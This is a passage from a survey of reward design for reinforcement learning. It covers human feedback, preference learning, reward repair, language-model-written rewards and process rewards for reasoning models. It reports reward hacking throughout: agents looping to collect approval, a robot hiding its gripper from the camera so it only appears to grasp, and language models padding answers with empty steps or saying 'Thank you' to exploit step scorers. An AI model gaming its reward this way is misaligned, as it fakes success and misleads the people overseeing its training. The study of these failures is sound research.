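Nineteen people trained the car, and nine trained agents to play Tetris. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program, and Knox and Stone told none of them anything about the learning algorithm. The four car trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm reached about 30 after hundreds of games. The best Tetris programs eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learn nothing in their first few hundred games.

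These trainers knew the task and could express that knowledge without writing a formula. Knox and Stone had already chosen the features of the Tetris board, the window for delayed feedback and the size of each adjustment.

### Why approval should not be added up

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, a TAMER agent looks only for the action with the most immediate approval, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. The feedback is therefore closer to a Q-value than to a reward, and an agent that adds it up over time counts the same future benefit again at every step. Marklund and colleagues showed that an agent can behave badly when its designer confuses reward with value in this way.

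People also approve more than they disapprove. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined records from 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. All but one gave more positive than negative feedback, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive feedback even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

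When a trainer gives a lot of approval, the agent can probably find a loop that earns more approval than disapproval. Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits, and they are the same as the reward cycles that made the simulated bicycle go in circles. Suppose a goal is 19 steps away, and a trainer gives 1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back. The agent then gains 0.5 each time it steps forward and back.

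| Discount factor γ | Walk to the goal, where the run ends | Step forward and back forever | Walk to the goal, return to the start and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 18.8 | 250 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent that maximises this return avoids the goal because reaching it ends the approval. This happens even though the trainer did nothing unreasonable. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards, 1 and −0.5, and walks straight to the goal.

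Knox and Stone tested learned rewards by turning the feedback of 19 Mountain Car trainers into fixed reward functions. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents drove well at first but got worse as they learned to collect more approval.

Those trainers had been teaching a short-sighted agent, so their feedback may have suited only short-sighted agents. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents that used the discount factor being tested, γ, which ranged from 0 to 1. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 squares, and the success rate fell steadily as γ rose. Of the 42 models of the trainers' feedback, 35 contained at least one loop with a net positive reward. One trainer whose agent had γ = 0.9 tried to adapt and found that only the punishment key worked.

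An agent that ignores future rewards avoids these loops, but its trainer has to teach it every move. The agent learns what to do in each place but not where it is supposed to end up, so a blocked path can make its training useless.

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports a partial solution. When the agent reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start and lets it keep collecting feedback, as in the last column of the table, so the agent no longer loses approval by reaching the goal. With this change, people successfully trained an agent with γ = 0.99, and that agent could also cope better when its surroundings changed.

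That agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is practical only in a small world. When Knox and Stone updated the squares near the agent more often than distant ones, as most algorithms do, the excess of positive feedback caused problems again. A trainer with the same habits could therefore succeed or fail depending on how the software distributes its updates, which the trainer never sees.

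### Choosing between two clips

People find it easier to compare two attempts consistently than to give each one a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgments and supplies the agent's rewards. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts and learns from the rewards that the model predicts.
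2. The program selects pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

To connect choices with rewards, the program uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r̂ is the predicted reward and the sums run over the steps of each clip, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

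P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ r̂ in A) / [exp(Σ r̂ in A) + exp(Σ r̂ in B)]

If clip A has a total predicted reward of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the formula gives clip A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the person picks clip B, the program raises the predicted rewards in B and lowers those in A. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this allowance, one careless answer about two very different clips could distort the model.

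In the best-known experiment from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person completed in less than an hour. The robot could land upright and repeat the movement. It gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background.

OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task:

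reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

This worked too, but they found the result "a lot less elegant". The formula shows why a backflip is hard to specify. Spin and height are easy to measure, and an expert can guess that both matter, but the formula has no term for landing upright. Someone comparing clips will notice a bad landing even if they hadn't thought about landings beforehand.

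The comparison was informal. Members of the research team gave the feedback and also judged which flip looked better. The hour of feedback does not include the much longer time they needed to build the system, although they could reuse the system for other tasks.

Better evidence that non-experts can do this comes from tasks where the researchers knew the reward function but hid it from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, usually in three to five seconds each. On simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, though each human-feedback result came from a single training run. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In Qbert, the agent did not learn to pass the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

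In two tasks, human feedback worked better than expected because people gave hints. Contractors judging a four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which was useful shaping. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's own score. The contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the score with a similar algorithm. A learned reward can therefore combine the task with hints about how to do it, just as a hand-written one can. However, nobody chose the size of these hints or checked whether they changed the optimal policy.

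### What the engineer still has to decide

The two clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to every predicted reward changes none of the predicted choices, and the comparisons can't determine that constant. As the earlier example of the goal and the pit showed, a constant can change the optimal policy when runs end early. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a standard size. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because the end of a run can reveal what the task is. Without early endings, the constant can't change the optimal policy.

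The agent's rewards keep changing as the reward model learns, so the researchers chose algorithms that work when rewards change. For the robots, they also had to adjust a setting that encourages exploration. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk that the agent would learn a bad policy from early errors and be unable to unlearn it.

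Choosing which clips to show also takes some knowledge of the algorithm. The program trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The engineer also has to know when to stop collecting feedback. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the reward model had never seen. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Comparisons collected throughout training could correct such errors as they appeared.

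Even current feedback works only if people can see what the agent is doing. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* also acknowledges that agents could exploit the learned reward.

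*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) explains why better data alone can't rule this out. Suppose a learned reward function ranks policies even slightly differently from the true one, and the agent can adopt any policy. Then, except in trivial cases, some change of policy raises the learned return but lowers the true return. The paper concludes that designers must restrict the available policies, limit how far the agent optimises the reward, or give up optimising reward functions altogether. The safe amount of optimisation depends on both the algorithm and the reward model.

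### Many rewards fit the same answers

More data may not identify the true reward either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies what a program could learn from unlimited, error-free data. It treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations, such as an expert's behaviour or a ranking of runs. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two reward functions produce the same observations, so no amount of that data can distinguish them, and the true reward is only partially identifiable.

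For example, an expert who maximises a reward modified by potential-based shaping may behave exactly like one who maximises the original, and comparisons of complete runs that start in the same state don't reveal the difference.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that a source is good enough if any two reward functions it can't distinguish give the same result for whatever the designer wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. A designer who needs only an optimal policy for the same environment can therefore accept a shaped version of the true reward.

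The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. For example, demonstrations on Gleave and colleagues' predictable grid could not have shown which of their two reward functions would lead to the right behaviour once some moves failed. Collecting data in several environments, or combining demonstrations with comparisons, can remove some of the ambiguity.

Even when two reward functions have the same optimal policies, one may be much easier to learn from. In the robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues, agents did slightly better with a reward model trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the model was easier to learn from because it had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. The method does not guarantee that a learned reward will have this advantage.

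### Stating a goal instead

Another way to avoid numbers is to list the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door", and let a planning program find the actions. Many researchers assume this is easier for non-experts than writing a reward. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (2025), Rani, Booth and Sreedharan tested this assumption with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course.

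Participants watched a video of a robot or a self-driving car doing a simple task, then tried to specify the behaviour both as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they ticked the facts that had to be true. For the reward, they filled in a table with a score for taking each action while each fact was true. Rani and colleagues ran the experiment three times, with different participants and some changes to the materials.

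| Version | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also marked facts that stopped being true | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts only, one task | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the original version, people often included intermediate steps in their goals. For example, they ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. A reward function can include such steps more naturally. When the videos marked the facts that had stopped being true, the difference between goals and rewards nearly disappeared. Participants still strongly preferred goals. In the original version, they took about 149 seconds to specify a reward and 82 seconds to specify a goal.

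Rani and colleagues' participants faced fewer difficulties than the trained designers who failed on the Hungry Thirsty grid, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Their tasks were predictable, the agent could not get stuck in a loop, and a program calculated the optimal behaviour exactly. This meant participants didn't have to foresee repeated rewards, slow exploration or an unsuitable scale. The study suggests that people without AI training can often state a simple task in numbers when they don't have to account for how the agent learns. Four of the 21 correct rewards in the original version would also have given other behaviour an equally high score.

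### Asking people about trade-offs

Shi and Knox instead have people identify their objectives and choose how to measure them. A program then finds the weights by showing people pairs of invented outcomes and asking which they prefer, so nobody needs to watch an agent.

Suppose a reward has only two terms, time and money, and a passenger values a minute saved at between $0 and $2. The program could ask whether the passenger would pay $10 to save ten minutes. Either answer halves the range, to below or above $1 a minute. After seven questions that each halve the range, it is less than two cents wide. With more terms, each answer rules out a large share of the remaining combinations of weights. Shi and Knox show that the number of questions existing methods need is roughly proportional to the number of terms times the logarithm of the precision required.

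With this method, a person's answers never contradict each other, because each question concerns only what the earlier answers left open. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the program can't detect a mistake. If a passenger who values a minute at $1.80 answers the first question wrongly, every later question will be about values below $1, and the estimate will approach $1 however carefully the passenger answers them. Asking some questions twice would catch such errors, but the passenger would have to answer more questions.

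The weights also apply to the results of a whole trip, so the agent may receive too little guidance along the way. Shi and Knox suggest adding shaping terms if this happens, but choosing them would require knowledge of the learning algorithm. So far, they have proposed the framework and supported it with mathematical proofs, but they have not tested it with people or trained an agent on the resulting rewards.

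### Repairing a reward that someone has written

A hand-written reward is often mostly right, and starting again from comparisons discards what its designer knew. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g starts at zero. The program trains an agent on the current reward, then pairs the agent's runs with runs from a reference policy. The reference policy might be an older controller or a policy that imitates a few human examples. A person picks the better run in each pair, the program updates g, and the cycle repeats.

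Many corrections could explain the same choices, so the method favours small ones. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method favours leaving both runs' rewards alone. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better one's, because most loopholes come from rewarding something too generously. The method relaxes both preferences over time in case the written reward is wrong in some other way.

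In the four-step corridor, a correction of −3 for each step back would make pacing unprofitable. It would leave the designer's bonus in place and change the reward only for steps back.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules when few people were infected |
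| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
| Controlling self-driving cars on a highway | Rewarded average speed | Blocked the on-ramp so that other cars could not merge |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Used a sprinkler square that made them look watered |

After two rounds of repair, the method did much better than the alternatives on three of the tasks and matched the best alternative on the highway task. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and learning a correction without the reference policy. The method also outperformed the reference policy on every task, and still did well when that policy was random.

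In these tests, a program rather than people made the choices, using the true reward and the Bradley–Terry formula. The simulated judges therefore behaved exactly as the method assumes, which real people may not do. Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, and one clip shows three moves towards the exit while another shows three moves away from it. Both clips total −3, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would pick the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that, for short clips, people's choices seem to depend more on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They compare complete runs to reduce this problem, though these may be tiring for a person to watch, since an insulin run, for example, lasts 5,760 steps.

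Repairing the reward did not remove the need to limit training. When the researchers trained new agents for longer on the repaired rewards, performance stayed the same or improved on the highway and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task. They could detect the decline because they had the true reward for comparison. A hospital would not have the true reward, so it would have to track the patient's health separately and stop training when health began to decline, even if the return was still rising.

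## Can a language model write the reward function?

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models such as GPT-4, which can write code from a plain-language description, to do much of the trial and error in reward design. The model writes several reward functions, a program trains an agent on each one, and the model revises its code based on the results.

### How the loop works

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares methods of this kind and describes the steps that most of them share:

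1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward function that came with it.
2. It writes one or more candidate reward functions, usually in Python.
3. Software checks that each candidate runs without errors.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each candidate.
5. The system scores the trained agents and keeps the best candidate.
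6. The model reads a report on how training went and writes new versions of that candidate.

In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight candidate reward functions. The agent trained with the best one succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the agent trained with the worst never succeeded. Both functions came from the same description, so someone who asked for only one could have received either.

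The scores in step 5 can come from the task metric or from a model that watches the agent. Most published systems use the task metric.

### Eureka and Text2Reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to search for the reward function that would make a given algorithm do best on the task metric. Finding that function is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues. Eureka tried up to 400 functions per task, in five separate searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidates.

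After each round, the model receives a record of how the task metric and every term of the best reward changed during training. The metric alone would show that an agent had failed but not why. Ma and colleagues also included the terms to show how well the algorithm was optimising each one, since a reward's effect depends on the algorithm. Removing the term-by-term record lowered the average score on nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

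One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object. An early version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand scored higher by staying away. The revision gave a higher reward the closer the fingertips were, and also penalised spinning the object too fast.

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The researchers who created the tasks had written the human rewards. Those rewards had an advantage because the settings of the learning algorithm, PPO, had been tuned for them, but Eureka also had one because its search had already selected its rewards using the same metric that graded them.

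Searches that started from a human reward beat both the human rewards and the searches that started from nothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter, since that is mostly common sense, but are less good at building a reward from them, which takes experience with reinforcement learning. If so, the model and the loop mainly make up for what designers don't know about the algorithm.

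*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relies on a person's comments instead of a score. An expert writes a compact summary of the simulator, and GPT-4 writes a reward from this summary and a short goal. After training, a user watches videos of the agent and comments in ordinary language. For example, a simulated four-legged robot told to lie down lay the wrong way up until a user pointed this out.

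On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, rewards written without such comments did about as well as expert-written ones or better. One of these rewards, for opening a door, left out the expert's final stage of holding the door steady. Xie and colleagues explain that this made the task easier to learn and that the robot finished it in a slightly different way. The change is an improvement only if the door doesn't need to be steady.

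Later systems mostly changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate reward functions in a tree so the search can return to earlier ones. Michel Ma and colleagues combined model-written rewards with a vision-language model's preferences and human feedback to train Gran Turismo racing agents competitive with GT Sophy.

The additional complexity has brought limited gains. *A Bird's-Eye View* compared six published methods using the same amount of training for each. REvolve did best on most sets of tasks, and no other method was consistently ahead of the rest. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds of revision added less and less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights.

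### Two common mistakes

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues examined how reward functions written by a language model go wrong. They trained every agent with PPO, mainly in small grid worlds where the agent must, for example, fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the rewards from a basic prompt, and two mistakes recurred.

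Reward flooding occurs when bonuses given at every step outweigh the reward for the task. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward. The task gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent could get as much reward from 50 steps of wandering as from finishing. It learned to walk in circles, a typical reward cycle, and succeeded about 5% of the time. Bonuses like this can change the optimal policy, unlike the potentials that Müller and Kudenko obtained from vision-language models.

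The other mistake was misreading the interface. The grid worlds number their actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but the model sometimes treated the numbers as directions of travel. It also used data fields that were not in the documentation.

A program checked for such mistakes by training an agent for 500 short runs. If the agent earned a reward of more than 0.5 per run but succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program warned the model about possible flooding. The model could then revise the function up to three times.

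In one case, the first function gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps was worth as much as opening the door, and the agent succeeded in 29% of the test runs. In its first revision, the model removed the per-step bonus and rewarded new progress across the grid, and success rose to 67%. An agent trained on the final version succeeded 99% of the time.

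The table gives average success rates over ten training runs for five of the nine grid tasks.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey, 5×5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
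| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped most on the first two tasks, where an agent rarely succeeded without them. On the other three, the agent could already learn something from the success reward alone, and adding the model's first attempt made results worse. The human-written reward for FourRooms did even worse.

Success also varied widely between functions, which the averages don't show. On the larger DoorKey grid, some first attempts worked almost perfectly, while others almost never worked. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of these functions, with five random seeds each, and estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variation in success.

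### Does revision help, or do better instructions?

The prompt for revision included a list of common mistakes to avoid, as well as the test results. Success on KeyCorridor was 86.7% with the full prompt, 70.7% without the specific warnings, and 11.5% when the researchers also removed the list, leaving only the numerical results. Much of the improvement therefore came from human-written general advice about reward design.

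For a fairer comparison, they gave the model a full description of the interface and the same list of mistakes from the start. They then compared its first reward function with its revised one, using three language models.

| Model | Task | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 91.1% | 99.9% |
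| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Revision raised the average in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making six comparisons. With ten runs per case, the test had little power to detect an improvement, so revision may still help. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and six stayed the same. When only four runs differ, the smallest possible p-value for this test is 0.125 (2 in 16), which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even without the correction.

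The full description did seem to prevent one of the two mistakes, since every function in this comparison passed an automatic check for interface errors. There was less evidence that the specific diagnoses helped. In an alternative with the same number of model calls and training runs, Haiku wrote two functions, revised the better one twice without any diagnosis, and kept the best of the four. This gave higher averages on both tasks, 98.4% and 61.7%, though again the differences could be due to chance.

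The diagnoses did harm when Wang and colleagues applied them to simulated running and hopping robots. These tasks reward forward speed at every step and have no point at which the robot succeeds, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The program flagged high reward without success as a sign of flooding, and the model responded to these warnings by removing useful terms. Revision still did no better than a single attempt when the warnings were based on whether the reward was rising or falling. The hopping robot scored 472 after revision but 882 when the researchers kept the simulator's own reward and used the same total number of runs for training.

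The study shows that a model's first reward can be unreliable in small tasks with sparse rewards, and that good documentation and a list of known mistakes help considerably. It doesn't show that diagnosing each fault works better than writing several functions and keeping the best. It also doesn't show how the rewards would work with algorithms other than PPO. The models may have seen these grid worlds in their training data, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

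### Judging the behaviour as well as the result

A success rate can't distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot was supposed to stand behind a package, keep in contact with it and push it, but the robot trained with a reward designed by Eureka threw the package instead.

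Their own system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), splits the instruction into steps and writes a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 looks at images from several runs alongside the rewards earned at each moment. It scores every step as failed, partly done or done, and explains why. RDA keeps the candidate with the best average score, then uses the explanations to revise the list of steps and the reward.

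In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest against the package instead of using its hands. RDA rewrote the step to require both hands and multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by a score for the hand with the weaker contact. Pushing with the chest then earned almost nothing from that term, however fast the package moved.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the rewards that came with the simulators. RDA and Eureka both used GPT-5. GPT-4.1 then rated how well videos of the trained robots matched the instructions. The table gives these ratings, called alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

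| Source of the reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | 52% |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 74% | 0.16 | 5% |
| Success only | 0.28 | 17% | 0.07 | 0% |

On the tabletop tasks, Eureka did nearly as well as RDA without images of the robot. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's robots followed the instructions better than Eureka's but succeeded less often. RDA had some advantage on alignment because one model's judgment guided its search and another model's judgment graded the result.

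The ratings can also be wrong. On a basketball task, RDA's robots received a perfect alignment score of 1.00 but never met the benchmark's condition for success. Lee and colleagues found that the reward for catching the ball had discouraged the robot from exploring throws.

### What people still have to supply

Language models can now supply much of the ordinary task knowledge that goes into a reward. Given a sentence and some source code, they can work out that a robot has to get behind a package before pushing it. They still need an accurate description of the simulator, as the errors with numbered actions showed.

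The loop also reduces the need to predict how the learning algorithm will respond, because it trains an agent and measures the result. But it tests each reward with only one algorithm and one configuration, so it can overfit the reward to them, as Booth and colleagues found human designers doing. A team that changes its algorithm may have to repeat the search. A complete RDA search on one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

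Someone still has to define success. Eureka needs the task metric as code, and RDA's prompts include the simulator's condition for success. On a real robot, people may have to build this measure from examples. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent wrote a program to detect from camera images whether a robot had fastened a zip tie. People first recorded and labelled a few minutes of successes and failures, and specified how accurate and fast the detector had to be.

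Even with a clear measure of success, the reward needs some design. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the goal was for a four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. When the reward was height itself, the robot learned to stand as tall as it could. Jumping would have taken it higher, but it would have had to crouch first and temporarily lose reward. A system that searches for rewards can look for one that encourages the crouch, but only because someone has already chosen height as the measure of success.

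If this success measure has a loophole, a search that covers more candidate rewards is more likely to find it. Suppose one candidate in ten teaches the humanoid to throw the package, the others teach it to push, and throwing scores slightly better on the measure. A designer who tries one candidate has a 10% chance of getting a robot that throws. Trying 16 candidates and keeping the highest scorer raises that chance to 81%, and trying 80 makes it almost certain.

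*A Bird's-Eye View* found a more worrying example in a simulated care robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. Trained with a reward from one of these searches, the robot scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The benchmark's main reward did not adequately penalise this.

A model that watches videos might not have caught the problem, because force is hard to see. When two of the researchers judged from videos whether the robot had completed its task, their judgments correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid ones. Models also make mistakes when the evidence is visible. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 vision-language systems for detecting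 failed robot actions had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%.

A model acting as judge sometimes lacks the evidence it needs. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a study in which a vision-language model had been scoring clips where the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this by watching the clips themselves, and had to render them again from a better angle.

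## Does the same difficulty arise in training language models?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. Once a model has learned to predict text, they give it questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and reward it for getting them right. The model is the agent. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the state as the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action as the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

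The basic reward, called an outcome reward, is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It is as sparse as the reward at the maze exit, since a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any reward. Designers therefore often add process rewards, which score the individual steps of a solution. They also add rewards for following a format, for longer or shorter responses, or for programs that pass some of their tests. These additions serve the same purpose as shaping rewards and fail in many of the same ways.

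### Points for every step

To score the steps, designers usually train a process reward model, a neural network that predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used one to train a small language model with PPO. Rewarding only the final answer raised the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the step scores to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and later fell further.

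The model had learned to write many short, empty steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored over 0.9 each, and then single words and an emoji. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13. The return for the whole answer was 146. In the training setup that Gao and colleagues describe, a correct answer was worth 5 points, so six empty steps could score more than solving the problem. Like the soccer robot that kept touching the ball, the model could collect the bonus any number of times.

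Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the problem comes more from adding up the step scores than from the scores themselves. They replace the sum with the minimum, reasoning that one wrong step is enough to spoil a solution. The table compares the sum and the minimum for some made-up solutions.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
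| Contains an error | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Contains an error, plus ten empty steps | The same, then 0.9 ten times | 11.0 | 0.2 |

With the sum, a wrong solution with padding beats a sound one. With the minimum, padding gains nothing.

Cheng and colleagues tried both the sum and the minimum on a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, which averaged 39.5% on five tests before training. With the sum, training collapsed at the 25th update, and by the 80th the average had fallen to around 30%. The model had learned to write about how it would approach the problem without solving it, because those steps scored well. They report that the average rose to 49.3% with the minimum, but the five scores they list average 48.3%, the same as with outcome rewards alone. Training with process rewards took about 30% as many updates as training with outcome rewards alone to reach a given accuracy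 on one of the tests.

The best result, 53.3%, came from using the minimum on all the problems and also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of them. Nearly all of that improvement came from one test, a 2023 competition where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The combination also did best on two other models, by 2 to 4 points.

The minimum can also be exploited. Adding a step can never raise it, so training can favor leaving steps out. After about 270 updates with process rewards alone, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model scores each step without seeing later ones, so its scores did not reflect the lack of a solution. Checking some final answers prevented this.

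### Paying for progress

Gao and colleagues tried two other repairs, called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and turns any positive result into zero, so only steps that score below the threshold affect the total. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step before the final one keeps its full score. If the three steps before the final one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. Adding steps in between would not change that total.

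Delta looks like potential-based shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite order. With potentials that end at zero, the rewards from any step onwards would add up to minus the previous step's score, which the model can no longer affect. With Delta, they add up to the score of the step the model is choosing, so the choice still depends on the scores.

Suppose the model can write a tidy step that scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer half the time, or a rough one that scores 0.5 and leads to a correct answer 55% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 5 points, then under Delta the tidy step is worth 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and the rough one 0.5 + 2.75 = 3.25. Delta therefore favours the tidy step even though it is less likely to lead to a correct answer, whereas potential-based shaping would favour the rough one.

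Clip and Delta together stopped the padding but improved accuracy little over the outcome reward alone. On the small model, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 31.4%. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.9.

Later methods use the formula in its original direction. *TACO* (2026), for example, checks whether the model would answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the difference. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) rewards each increase in a score for the quality of the reasoning. Over a whole answer, these increases add up to the score of the finished text. As in the building with two exits, the last state keeps its potential, so the total is a bonus for reasoning that the scoring model rates highly. This bonus could outweigh a small difference in the chance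 that the answer is right.

*TACO* states the rule about final states but uses the theorem only to argue for the form of its reward. The theorem's guarantee no longer strictly applies, partly because the training algorithm rescales the rewards before the model learns from them.

### Learning from a group of answers

That algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which many developers use because it needs no separate network to estimate values. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The program gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

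advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The table shows the result for groups of four answers.

| Rewards | Advantage of the first answer | Advantage of the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 5, 5, 5 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
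| 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

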